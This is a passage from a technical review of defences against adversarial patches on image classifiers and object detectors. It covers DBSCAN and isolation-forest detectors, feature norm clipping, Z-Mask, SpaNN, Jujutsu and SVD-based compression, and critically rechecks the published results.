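The isolation forest replaced an earlier detector from the same group. *Anomaly Unveiled* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) also cut the image into overlapping fragments and flattened them, but searched for outliers with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm. A fragment is a core of a cluster if at least a minimum number of fragments, minPts, lie within a distance eps of it. Cores within eps of each other belong to the same cluster, and other fragments join a cluster if they lie within eps of one of its cores. DBSCAN labels the remaining fragments as noise, and the defence treats them as the patch. It replaces all the pixels of each noise fragment with the fragment's average colour, which worked better than the minimum or maximum.

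Unlike ODDR's ranking, DBSCAN does not have to flag a set quota of fragments. If every fragment of a clean image belongs to a cluster, the defence flags nothing. But a single value of eps has to suit the whole image. Fragments of a smooth wall lie close together, while fragments of foliage may be far from every other fragment, in which case DBSCAN labels them as noise.

The published settings cannot all apply to a 224×224 image. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique report the best results with windows of 40×40 pixels, a stride of 8, eps = 0.4 and minPts = 1201. These windows give 24 × 24 = 576 fragments, so no fragment can have 1,201 neighbours. DBSCAN would label every fragment as noise, and the defence would overwrite the entire image. A common rule of thumb sets minPts to at least one more than the number of dimensions, and a 20×20 colour window has 1,200 dimensions. The value may therefore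 come from an experiment with smaller windows, which the tuning also covered. Windows of 20×20 pixels with a stride of 5 would give 1,681 fragments, enough for minPts = 1201 to work.

The distance also needs explaining. If eps is a Euclidean distance and pixel values run from 0 to 1, two 40×40 fragments that differ by 0.01 at every position are 0.69 apart, well above the eps of 0.4. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know how the vectors were scaled.

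The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet validation images and separate patches in five sizes. The Google patch appeared at random positions, and the LaVAN patch always appeared in the upper left corner. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Its accuracy without a patch was 78.4%.

| Patch size | Google patch, no defence | Google patch, defended | LaVAN, no defence | LaVAN, defended |
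|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38×38 | 38.8 | 67.1 | 10.2 | 63.6 |
| 41×41 | 21.1 | 67.2 | 8.3 | 61.8 |
| 44×44 | 14.2 | 60.9 | 4.8 | 64.7 |
| 47×47 | 9.0 | 64.7 | 1.0 | 68.9 |
| 50×50 | 4.5 | 67.4 | 2.0 | 62.1 |

The attack gets much stronger as the patch grows, but accuracy with the defence shows no trend. If the defence missed many patches, accuracy should fall at larger sizes, where an undetected patch almost always causes a misclassification. So most of the remaining loss of about 10 to 18 points probably comes from the defence's changes to the rest of the image, unless larger patches are also easier to find. Accuracy jumps by up to almost 7 points between neighbouring sizes, which is too much to be chance in a test of 10,000 images. These jumps may come from the particular patch made for each size or from how it lined up with the windows.

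ResNet-152 and VGG-19 gave similar results, between 57.1% and 70.8% across both attacks. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, defended accuracy was between 71.2% and 81.7% for the three models.

The defence's effect on accuracy for clean images is uncertain. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique report accuracies of 81.2%, 78.4% and 74.2% for their defence on clean ImageNet images. The later ODDR paper lists the same figures for the same three models without a defence. Either DBSCAN never changed a result on clean images, which would be surprising for a method that loses this much accuracy under attack, or the figures describe the undefended models.

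The comparison with other defences also overstates Anomaly Unveiled's advantage. Anomaly Unveiled scores 67.1% against the Google patch, ahead of 64.34% for Jedi, but the Jedi figure comes from Tarchoun and colleagues' experiment, where ResNet-50 had a lower clean accuracy. Anomaly Unveiled restored 71% of the accuracy that the attack removed, about the same as Jedi's 72%.

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues later compared both detectors for ODDR, isolation forests improved the overlap between the detected cluster and the true patch by up to 20% over DBSCAN on ImageNet. This is the best case, so the typical gain is smaller.

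DBSCAN can also detect a patch as a cluster instead of as noise. SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, applies it to the locations of strong responses in a network's feature map, where the patch appears as a dense cluster, and discards the points that DBSCAN labels as noise. Whether a patch is noise or a cluster depends on which distances the defence measures. Anomaly Unveiled compares the pixels of image fragments, while SpaNN measures how far apart responses are in the feature map.

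### Mahalanobis distance and the two peaks

Both detectors assume that patch fragments differ from the rest of the image. As evidence, Chattopadhyay and colleagues plotted the Mahalanobis distance of every fragment from the overall distribution of fragments in the same image:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a fragment written as a vector, μ is the average fragment, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. If each fragment had only one value, the formula would give the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

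The covariance matters for images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose the brightness of two neighbouring pixels has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. If both are 2, the distance is about 2.1. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the distance is 8.9, although each value is just as far from its mean as before. A patch full of abrupt changes breaks the usual relation between neighbours in many places, so it is far from the average fragment.

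The plot had two peaks, and the fragments on the patch had clearly higher distances than the others, even though including them in the distribution pulled its mean and covariance towards them. This result supports the premise but doesn't test the detectors, since neither DBSCAN nor the isolation forest computes this distance. An isolation tree can detect an unusual combination of two pixels only if it splits on both, which is rare when a path includes at most 8 of 1,200 values.

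The formula also leaves out a necessary step. The covariance matrix S of 1,200 values has an inverse only if it is estimated from more than 1,200 fragments, and the image supplies 441. If no fragment is a weighted mixture of the others, the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, puts all 441 at the same distance, 20.95, and the plot would show a single spike. To get two peaks, the paper must have used shorter vectors or a simpler covariance matrix, such as one that ignores most of the correlations. That choice affects how far apart the peaks are.

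### Targeted cuts in PatchBlock

Random cuts waste effort, because many of them pass through the middle of a crowd of similar fragments. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, adapted ODDR to small devices such as the computers in cameras and robots, and changed how the trees choose their cuts. At each step the algorithm draws several positions at random, looks for the best threshold at each one, and uses the position and threshold that separate the fragments most clearly. The measure is a separability index:

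separation = |mean(left) − mean(right)| · Var(all) / (Var(left) + Var(right))

The index is high when the two groups are far apart and each group is compact. For the earlier values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50, a cut between 13 and 50 has an index of about 7,300, while a cut between 11 and 12 has an index of 11. In this example, a random threshold falls in the gap between 13 and 50 most of the time, but a targeted one always does.

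To save time, PatchBlock doesn't try every threshold. It moves through the sorted values and adjusts its step size to the slope of the index, with steps of up to 3% of the values where the index is falling and shorter steps where it is rising. The search may skip the best threshold, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it as approximately optimal.

Targeted cuts also mean an average fragment may no longer score 0.5, because the formula for c(n) assumes random trees. As with ODDR, this doesn't affect the ranking.

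PatchBlock uses larger windows of 50 pixels, each with 7,500 values, and a much stricter threshold of 1%, presumably treating the top 1% of fragments as anomalous. (The algorithm as written keeps the top (1 − c)·n scores, so c = 0.01 would flag 99% of the image.) With a stride of half the window, as in ODDR, a 224×224 image would yield 49 fragments, and 1% of 49 is less than one. The stride must be 19 pixels or less for this setting to flag one whole fragment.

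PatchBlock has no cluster filter, so it compresses the flagged fragments without checking whether they form a group or placing a separate mask. It therefore alters every image, including clean ones, as long as the quota comes to at least one fragment. A single 50×50 window covers 5% of a 224×224 image. ODDR can leave an image unchanged if it finds no cluster. But altering one window is a much smaller change than ODDR's 66 flagged fragments might lead to, and PatchBlock avoids the problem of a corner patch that is too small to form a cluster.

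### Is a patch's mutual information high or low?

PatchBlock adds another signal, mutual information, which measures how much the values in one place reveal about the values in another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of pixel pairs with the values x and y, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares of each value alone. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x)·p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. If two windows contain the same pattern of half black and half white pixels, their mutual information is 1 bit.

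Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each fragment only with its neighbours, because comparing it with the entire image was too slow. They argue that a pixel in a natural image depends mainly on its surroundings. On a grid of 21×21 fragments, comparing only neighbours reduces the number of pairs from 97,020 to 1,640.

*PatchBlock* is hard to follow on how a patch affects mutual information. The introduction says that regions overlapping a patch have "abnormally high" mutual information. Later, the paper explains that natural images have strong local dependencies and that a patch disrupts them, but weaker dependence between neighbours should lower mutual information.

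*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure and starts from the second idea. It argues that a patch comes from a different source than the scene around it, so its surroundings reveal nothing about it and the mutual information should be low. For each window, the defence averages the mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right. Yet the published formulas then set the lowest values in the resulting map to zero and keep the highest 20%, after adding a second map based on how regions react to JPEG compression. Unless the code inverts the first map, PAD also looks for high mutual information.

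The two statements in *PatchBlock* may partly concern different quantities. The introduction refers to dependence between the colour channels of a fragment, while the later explanation refers to dependence between neighbouring fragments. A patch could have closely related colour channels and still be unrelated to the wall behind it. Position also matters, because a fragment in the middle of a large patch has only other patch fragments as neighbours, and only fragments near the patch's edge have neighbours from the scene.

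A more general explanation is that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either window. If every pixel in a window of clear sky has the same value, its entropy is 0, so its mutual information with the sky next to it is also 0, even though one perfectly predicts the other. A patch has high entropy, so its mutual information can be high.

Small windows exaggerate the effect. Two unrelated 50×50 windows of pure noise with 256 grey levels have a true mutual information of 0. But there are 65,536 possible pairs of grey levels and only 2,500 pixel pairs to estimate their frequencies from, so nearly every pair that occurs looks like evidence of a connection. Applying the formula above to the raw counts gives about 4.6 bits, which is more than any window with 24 or fewer grey levels could reach, however closely it matched its neighbours.

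On this reading, a patch can disrupt local dependence and still have an abnormally high score, because the score mostly reflects disorder. The signal would then work for much the same reason as Jedi's entropy, and would also struggle with foliage and other busy textures. Jing and colleagues instead expect busy backgrounds to cause fewer problems, because neighbouring parts of a background remain related. Their results show that the map does help. With it alone, the detector YOLOv8n reached a mean average precision of 74.0% to 86.7% across five patches, compared with 78.7% to 88.9% with both maps. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the window would distinguish between the two explanations. If patches are independent of their surroundings, they should have a low ratio, provided the estimate corrects for small samples.

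It is also unclear how PatchBlock combines mutual information with the isolation forest. The pipeline diagram places both in the detection stage, but none of the four published algorithms computes or uses mutual information. The software evidently does compute it, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this takes about 60 of the roughly 72 milliseconds PatchBlock needs per image on a laptop. The software might use mutual information to select the fragments that enter the forest, add a value to each vector, or adjust the final scores, and each choice would give a different detector.

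## Finding patches by abnormal activity inside the network

PatchBlock and PAD search an image's pixels for patches, but an attacker can make a patch's pixels look ordinary. To change the output, the patch must still change what the network computes from those pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps. Each map is a grid, and each position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes one part of the image. If a patch covers 5% of the image and still determines the label, the vectors at its location should be unusually large, which researchers call over-activation.

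### Why a small patch produces large activations

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives this effect for classifiers that end in global average pooling. These classifiers average the vectors at all positions of the last feature map and score each label by how well the average matches that label's weights. ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 image to 7×7 positions, so each vector makes up only 1/49 of the average, and a patch that reaches only a few positions has to change their vectors a great deal to change the predicted label.

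Let f be the clean feature vector at a position, f* the change that the patch causes there, and ‖·‖ the norm, or length, of a vector. Yu and colleagues assume that the weights of the correct label and the attacker's label are perpendicular, that the clean vectors match the correct label perfectly, and that the patch pushes in the most effective direction. The attack then succeeds only if

√2 · Σ‖f*‖ > Σ‖f‖

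where both sums run over all positions. Suppose every clean vector has length 1 and the patch changes 9 of the 49 positions equally. Each change must then be longer than 49/(9√2), or about 3.9 times the length of a clean vector.

The argument works only if the patch's influence stays local. A position deep in the network can depend on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. The width of this field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but pixels near its centre matter far more than those at its edge. The effective receptive field, the part with most of the influence, grows in width only with the square root of the number of layers. Going from 25 to 100 layers makes the receptive field four times as wide but the effective one twice as wide.

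The same locality lets a defender trace a large vector back to the image. One step on ResNet-50's 7×7 map corresponds to 32 pixels, so a large vector in the second row and fifth column points to an area centred about 48 pixels down and 144 across. This grid is too coarse to outline a 40-pixel patch. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the patch stands out less there.

Yu and colleagues tested LaVAN patches on ResNet-50 and divided the change in the feature vectors at the patch by the average norm of the clean vectors. The ratio was 1.05 at the end of the first group of residual blocks (the repeated units that make up ResNet-50), then 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in the last feature map. They had estimated a minimum ratio of 2.2 for that map, and 99.2% of the tested images exceeded it. A defender can't compute this ratio without the clean image, but can compute the largest norm in the map,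 which also differed clearly between clean and patched images. These measurements support the dominance hypothesis better than Karmon and colleagues' experiment does.

*PatchGuard* (2020) exploits the effect. It uses networks with small receptive fields, which force an attacker to concentrate abnormally high values in a small region, and then masks the window with the strongest evidence for each label. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small pieces called tokens, show a similar effect. Hongwei Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that patches give their tokens large norms in the early layers and attract an abnormal amount of the network's attention.

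The derivation does not cover object detectors, which assign boxes to separate parts of an image instead of averaging over all of it.

### Limiting each vector with feature norm clipping

Feature norm clipping, the defence in the 2021 paper, does not try to decide where the patch is. It shortens every feature vector that is too long compared with the others in the same map:

g = (f/‖f‖) · min(‖f‖, α·m)

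Here f is the vector at one position, m is the average norm over all positions, and α is a setting slightly above or equal to 1. The fraction f/‖f‖ keeps the vector's direction, and the minimum limits its length. For example, suppose 48 vectors have length 10 and the one on the patch has length 100. The average is 11.8, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 13.0. The long vector's share of the total length falls from 17% to under 3%, and the other 48 vectors do not change.

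Yu and colleagues insert this step after each block of the network so that the patch's influence can't build up from layer to layer. Clipping has no parameters to train and adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation, but the defender has to run the training data through the modified network once to update the averages that its normalisation layers use.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly with α = 1.1. The attacker wanted the network to output the label "toaster". The attacker optimised the patches against the clipped network, which makes this a harder test than the ones Naseer et al. and Tarchoun et al. used for their main results.

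| Classifier | No patch, no defence | No patch, clipped | Google patch, no defence | Google patch, clipped | LaVAN, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

Clipping lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.8 to 6.1 points, because real objects also produce long vectors. PatchGuard reached 33.8% with ResNet-50 against the Google patch, though it is designed for networks with small receptive fields. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the two defences were practically equal at 54.7% and 54.6%.

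Yu and colleagues also tested cases that the theory fits less well, using LaVAN patches that covered 5% of the image and α = 1.0. Accuracy was 58.3% with a square patch and 55.4% with a strip four times as wide as it was high. The strip spans 44% of the image's width, so it affects more positions and needs to change each one less. Accuracy fell to 50.6% when the attacker fitted a separate patch to each image, a case that the derivation for universal patches does not cover.

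Clipping can also fail when the true object produces weak activations. In one example, a picture of chocolate sauce had so little texture that the patch's vectors, even after being shortened, still outweighed the sauce's. Cheng Yu's team later published a successor, Feature Norm Suppressing, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025).

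### Comparing several layers with clean data in Z-Mask

Clipping judges each vector against the rest of the same image. Z-Mask, by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, judges it against clean images and produces a mask. The defender first runs clean images through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (each entry of the feature vectors) in selected layers. For a new image, every activation h becomes a Z-score:

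z = (h − μ)/σ

If a channel normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 6 has a Z-score of 8. A single high score can be noise, but a patch should produce high scores across an area. Z-Mask therefore averages the scores over a large window around each position. In a 40×40 window, an isolated score of 40 adds only 0.025 to the average, while a 20×20 block of scores of 8 adds 2. Z-Mask then repeats this with smaller windows and multiplies each result by the previous one, rescaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. This keeps the areas that stand out at every window size. For detectors, the windows in the shallow layers measure 40×40, 25×25 and 10×10 positions on a resized map. The average over all channels then gives one heatmap per layer.

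Z-Mask merges these heatmaps into a shallow one and a deep one by taking the highest value at each position. Rossolini and colleagues found that the shallow heatmap outlines regions precisely but also highlights harmless ones. The deep heatmap is blurry but better at picking out patches, because over-activation from ordinary scenery tends not to spread to deeper layers. Z-Mask applies a soft threshold to the deep heatmap, multiplies the result by the shallow one, and applies another soft threshold to get a provisional mask M̃ with values between 0 and 1. It then measures the average strength of the over-activation inside that mask:

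d = Σ(H_S · H_D · M̃) / ΣM̃

H_S and H_D are the shallow and deep heatmaps. If d exceeds a limit, Z-Mask blacks out the input pixels where M̃ is above 0.5. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged, so, unlike ODDR, it has no quota to fill on clean images.

The defender fits the two soft thresholds, which have eight parameters in total, to examples of patched images. Some of these examples came from a modified attack that makes the patch somewhat less effective but lowers the activations it causes, to imitate the weaker response to a printed patch.

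Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on three detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. They also used APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs that each contain a printed patch. They report that Z-Mask outperformed earlier methods at detecting patches and protecting the models.

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is less favourable to Z-Mask. It tests 11 detectors against patches that hide people and were made without regard to the defence. Average precision for people was 30.74% without a defence, 56.71% with Z-Mask, 58.85% with Jedi and 71.58% with LGS. In the worst combination of detector and attack, average precision was 6.43% with Z-Mask, 18.96% with Jedi and 29.55% with LGS.

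The benefit also depended heavily on the model. With Z-Mask, average precision rose from 28.4% to 77.26% for YOLOv3, but only from 65.14% to 69.26% for YOLOv7, which the patches had harmed less. The worst result was for DDETR, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Rossolini and colleagues designed Z-Mask for convolutional models.

The type of attack may explain part of the gap between the two evaluations. The APRICOT patches make a detector report objects that aren't there, which requires strong evidence for an object. The patches in the benchmark only have to suppress a person's bounding box, which may be possible with smaller activations.

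### Many thresholds instead of one in SpaNN

Z-Mask still relies on a fixed limit for d. Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed SpaNN to avoid choosing a single threshold for which activations count as strong. It decides whether an image contains a patch in four steps:

1. It takes the output of the network's first convolutional layer and adds up the channels, which gives one number per position.
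2. It turns this map into 20 black-and-white versions. The thresholds are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the map's highest value, and positions at or above the threshold become white.
3. It groups the white positions in each version with DBSCAN. Only directly adjacent positions count as neighbours, since diagonal ones are √2 apart and the distance limit is 1. It then records the number of white positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster and how much that distance varies between clusters.
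4. It passes the resulting 80 numbers, as four curves, to a small neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1.

A patch changes the shape of the curves. Suppose the strongest response to a street scene is 10 and a patch raises the maximum to 20. The 40% threshold then moves from 4 to 8, and the responses to much of the street fall below it. This would explain why the number of white positions falls at lower thresholds in attacked images than in clean ones. SpaNN rescales each curve before classifying it, so the decision depends on how the clusters change from one threshold to the next. SpaNN doesn't use the number, size or shape of the patches.

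Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN only on clean images and images with one patch per attacked object or picture, then tested it on attacks with one, two and four patches. The table gives the percentage of images correctly identified as clean or attacked, counting only attacks that fooled the model. Guessing would score 50%. Themis, an earlier detector, also looks for strong first-layer activations but uses fixed thresholds, and raises an alarm if covering a suspicious window changes the output. The Jedi column shows results for a version similarly adapted to raise an alarm if the repaired image gives a different output.

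| Dataset and patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one | 96.66 | 97.66 | 89.07 |
| ImageNet, two | 96.64 | 63.90 | 82.98 |
| ImageNet, four | 97.33 | 57.79 | 80.01 |
| Pascal VOC, one per object | 86.13 | 80.45 | 65.15 |
| INRIA, one per person | 90.15 | 87.88 | 68.94 |

Themis is slightly better with a single patch on ImageNet but does little better than chance with four. Covering one of several patches often leaves enough of the attack to keep the wrong label, so the detector raises no alarm. Themis and this version of Jedi also can't be expected to detect a patch that failed to fool the model. SpaNN detected such images about as well as successful attacks, which could warn an operator before an attacker finds a patch that works.

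SpaNN had trained on AdvYOLO patches, but the Pascal VOC and INRIA tests used a natural-looking patch made with a diffusion model. The INRIA result rests on a small sample. The patch fooled the detector in only 66 of 288 images (22.92%), so the test used those 66 and their clean versions. SpaNN's lead over Themis was three images out of 132. On Pascal VOC, about 1,400 attacks succeeded, so the difference between the two methods is more reliable there.

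SpaNN's 96.66% accuracy could still mean frequent false alarms. Half the test images are clean, so if every error were a false alarm, SpaNN would flag 6.7% of clean images. SpaNN also only flags images and does not remove the patch. *Saliuitl* (2025) removes patches by locating them with a similar set of black-and-white maps and then painting over them.

The defender must retrain SpaNN's small network for each setting, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider its main limitation. On ImageNet, retraining used only 2% of the validation images. They also trained a version without patches, using clean images and random numbers in place of attacked examples. With 20 thresholds, this version identified 93.78% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 96.62% for the normal version. These figures include failed attacks. The patch-free version was less accurate on the natural-looking patch on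 Pascal VOC, at 71.74%.

### Moving the suspicious region to another picture

Large activations don't prove an attack, since a bird in an empty sky also determines the label of its photograph. Digital Watermarking, an early defence, erases the regions that most influence the output. When Yu and colleagues applied it to clean ImageNet images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 42.4%. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) adds a check based on the fact that a universal patch produces the same wrong label on almost any picture.

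Jujutsu computes how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted label, averaging over several noisy copies of the image. It smooths this map, finds the highest point and draws a box around it that covers about 20% of the image. It then pastes the contents of the box into two other pictures, at positions where they are least likely to hide the main object. If both pictures get the same label as the original image, Jujutsu treats the box as a patch, fills it in with a generative model and classifies the repaired image. If the repaired image keeps its old label, Jujutsu counts the detection as a false alarm.

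On ImageNet, the transplant test detected 93.37% of attacked images when patches covered 5% of the picture and 99.74% when they covered 7%. It wrongly flagged about 4% of clean images, often because the box contained a whole small object and the network gave the new picture that object's label. Checking the repaired image reduced false alarms to 1.74% and left 96.89% of attacks detected, averaged over patch sizes.

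Chen and colleagues report 77.47% robust accuracy after the repair, higher than the classifier's clean accuracy of 74.17%. This is possible because they count an image as attacked only if the classifier originally labelled it correctly, so the figure is not comparable with robust accuracies measured on all images.

Differences in patch size and search method may explain why Jujutsu succeeds at finding patches, although Karmon and colleagues found that gradient-based changes rarely concentrate on the patch. Their patches covered 2% of the image and they looked for an equally small window, while Jujutsu looks for larger patches with a box ten times that size. Jujutsu also smooths the map, which favours a dense region over isolated pixels. Its transplant test would probably miss a patch fitted to one picture and position, since such a patch need not work anywhere else.

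### What the network reveals that pixels do not

In principle, over-activation can expose a patch whose pixels look ordinary. SpaNN's results with the natural-looking patch and its lead over Jedi's entropy measure both fit this expectation. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues measured 53.86% robust accuracy for LGS, well below Jujutsu's 77.47%. But Zheng and colleagues found that LGS did better than Z-Mask on person detectors, so using the network's activations does not guarantee a better defence.

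The choice of layer also matters. The first layer of a convolutional network mostly responds to edges and colour contrasts, so SpaNN may partly measure the same fine texture as LGS. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the patch barely stood out in the early layers of ResNet-50. The argument that a patch must dominate the output applies most directly to the deep layers, where clipping and Z-Mask also operate.

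All four methods need access to the network's internals. Clipping changes its internal computation, Z-Mask and SpaNN use its feature maps, and Jujutsu needs its gradients. A company that rents a vision model and receives only labels can't use any of these methods as designed, but it could run LGS, Jedi or ODDR on its images before sending them to the model.

These defences also take more work to adapt to a new model than pixel-based ones do. Z-Mask needs new thresholds and new means and standard deviations for every layer it uses, and SpaNN needs new training examples. Clipping needs the least preparation because its limit is calculated from the image itself. Jujutsu's transplant test requires only the model's predictions, so a defender without access to gradients could in principle use a pixel-based method such as ODDR to choose the region, then check whether the model gives another picture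 the same label once that region is pasted into it.

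## Weakening a patch by reducing dimensionality

After a defence finds a suspicious region, it must stop that region from affecting the model. LGS darkens the region's sharpest pixels, Jedi paints over it and Z-Mask blacks it out. ODDR compresses the region with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength. It keeps only the strongest components, which should weaken the patch but leave any scenery in the region recognisable. DefensiveDR, an earlier defence from the same group, compresses the whole image and needs no detector.

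### How truncated SVD simplifies an image

One colour channel of an image is a matrix M with a brightness value for each pixel. SVD factorises it as

M = UΣVᵀ

Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of U are vertical patterns and the columns of V are horizontal ones, all of length 1. Multiplying out the product gives a sum of components:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

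Within one component, every row is a multiple of the same horizontal pattern v, and the entries of u are the multiples. The singular value is the component's overall strength. Truncated SVD keeps only the first k components. No other sum of k such components is closer to M in squared error.

In a photograph, the strongest component usually captures the broad distribution of light, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The next few add large shapes. Grass, hair and camera noise change from row to row, so a single component can't describe much of them. They are spread over many weak components, which truncation removes first.

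Truncated SVD best preserves patterns that repeat along rows and columns, whether coarse or fine. Vertical stripes one pixel wide survive any truncation because every row is the same, so they need only one component. A thin diagonal line across a 50×50 window needs 50 components of equal strength.

The defender usually sets the share of "information" to keep instead of choosing k directly. Suppose a channel has singular values 10, 5, 3 and 2. Their sum is 20, and the sum of their squares is 138.

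| Components kept | Share of the sum | Share of the squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping 85% of the sum of the singular values takes three components, but keeping 85% of the sum of their squares takes only two. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, and with two components the squared error is 9% of that total. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe ODDR's setting as a proportion of the singular values, not their squares. Statistical software often reports the share of the squares, so anyone reimplementing the defence could easily compress much more than intended.

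### Compressing the whole image in DefensiveDR

*DefensiveDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023; published at the Design Automation Conference in 2024) applies truncated SVD to every image before it reaches the classifier. The method treats all regions of the image alike, so it can't miss a patch or mask the wrong region.

The defender first compresses 1,000 ImageNet images, half of them patched, at retained shares between 90% and 99%, and fine-tunes the classifier on them. The defender then picks the share that gives the highest accuracy on patched images, provided accuracy on clean images falls by less than 2%, and compresses all later images at that share.

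The table shows the percentage of 10,000 patched ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Without a patch or a defence, its accuracy was 78.4%.

| Patch size | Google patch, no defence | Google patch, compressed | LaVAN, no defence | LaVAN, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38×38 | 38.8 | 66.2 | 10.2 | 68.8 |
| 41×41 | 21.1 | 53.3 | 8.3 | 59.4 |
| 44×44 | 14.2 | 46.6 | 4.8 | 55.6 |
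| 47×47 | 9.0 | 36.5 | 1.0 | 24.6 |
| 50×50 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

Compression restored 69% of the accuracy lost to the smallest Google patch, but only 27% of that lost to the largest. This contradicts the paper's claim that the defence works regardless of patch size. On clean images, accuracy with the defence was between 74.4% and 77.1%. The largest drop, 4.0 points, is twice the limit that Chattopadhyay and colleagues set themselves.

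The group tested Anomaly Unveiled, its DBSCAN defence, on Google patches of the same sizes, with the same undefended accuracies. The two defences perform almost equally against the 38×38 patch, but against the 50×50 patch Anomaly Unveiled still reaches 67.4% accuracy, compared with 24.5% for DefensiveDR. Mildly compressing the whole image evidently doesn't work as well against a strong patch as finding the patch and removing it.

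The best retained share also varied without a clear pattern. For the Google patch it was 95% at 38×38 pixels, 99% at 41×41 and 90% at 44×44. A defender who doesn't know the size of the next patch can't tune the retained share to it.

Fine-tuning makes the results harder to interpret, since a classifier that trains on patched images may learn to ignore patches even without SVD. Testing the fine-tuned classifier on uncompressed images would separate the two effects, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report such a test. They also describe the attacks as unseen, although they use patched images to prepare the defense.

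The paper also tests a second technique, t-SNE, which is mainly used to plot data. It gives data points new coordinates so that similar points lie close together. ResNet-50's accuracy with t-SNE was within about two percentage points of its accuracy with SVD. Unlike truncated SVD, t-SNE has no built-in way to turn the new coordinates back into an image, and the paper doesn't explain how the classifier processes them.

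When an attack is weak, compressing the whole image can lower accuracy further. The ODDR paper tests whole-image compression and ODDR against GDPA, an attack that generates a patch and a position for each image. Compression lowered accuracy on the attacked images from 62.1% to 58.6% for Inception v3 and from 69.8% to 58.9% for a Swin transformer, but raised it from 56.4% to 60.2% for ResNet-152. ODDR improved accuracy for all three models.

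The same comparison overstates ODDR's advantage against LaVAN. It lists 59.4% for whole-image compression on ResNet-152, but the DefensiveDR paper reports 68.3% for that model with a 38×38-pixel patch. The 59.4% figure matches the result for ResNet-50 with a 41×41 patch. Using 68.3% reduces ODDR's lead from 14.7 points to 5.8.

### Does the attack lie in the discarded components?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect SVD to separate useful information from adversarial noise. They reason that an attack must be imperceptible, so it can't alter the most important features and ends up in the weak components. This is plausible for the small perturbations of early adversarial examples but not for a patch, which is visible.

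On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, random noise of ±8/255 (a common limit for small perturbations) over a whole 224×224 channel has no component stronger than about 0.9. A 50×50 patch of random pixels has components with strengths up to about 4. A patch of the same size with black and white vertical stripes, on a grey background, adds a single component with a strength of 25, so a bold patch can be among the strongest components of the image.

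Suppose the patch of random pixels is on an evenly grey wall. The wall contributes one component of strength 112, and the patch contributes about 50 more, whose strengths add up to about 87. Keeping 95% of the total strength removes only about 4% of the patch's variance, because the patch is the only detailed thing in the image. In a busier scene, the result depends on how the patch's components mix with those of the scenery.

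The patch also affects which components are kept. SVD decomposes the patched image, so a strong pattern in the patch ranks high, like any other strong pattern. Components derived from clean photographs would not have this problem.

There is also a geometric argument for DefensiveDR. In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Chattopadhyay and colleagues infer that images lie close to the boundaries between classes, where a small change is enough to change the label, so reducing the number of dimensions should make attacks harder. But the classifier still receives a full-sized image. Even if SVD keeps only 50 of the 224 components, each channel can vary in 50 × (224 + 224 − 50) = 19,900 independent ways, which leaves an attacker many dimensions to work with.

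Results from other defences are also evidence against the premise. In the 2018 tests, JPEG compression recovered far less accuracy than LGS and did worse as the patches grew. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe more generally in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* that compression and denoising work less well against patches than against small perturbations.

Fine details do not explain why some patches are harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between natural-looking patches and others, although the natural-looking ones evaded defences more often. AdvYOLO's smoothness penalty also encourages patterns that SVD can store in fewer components.

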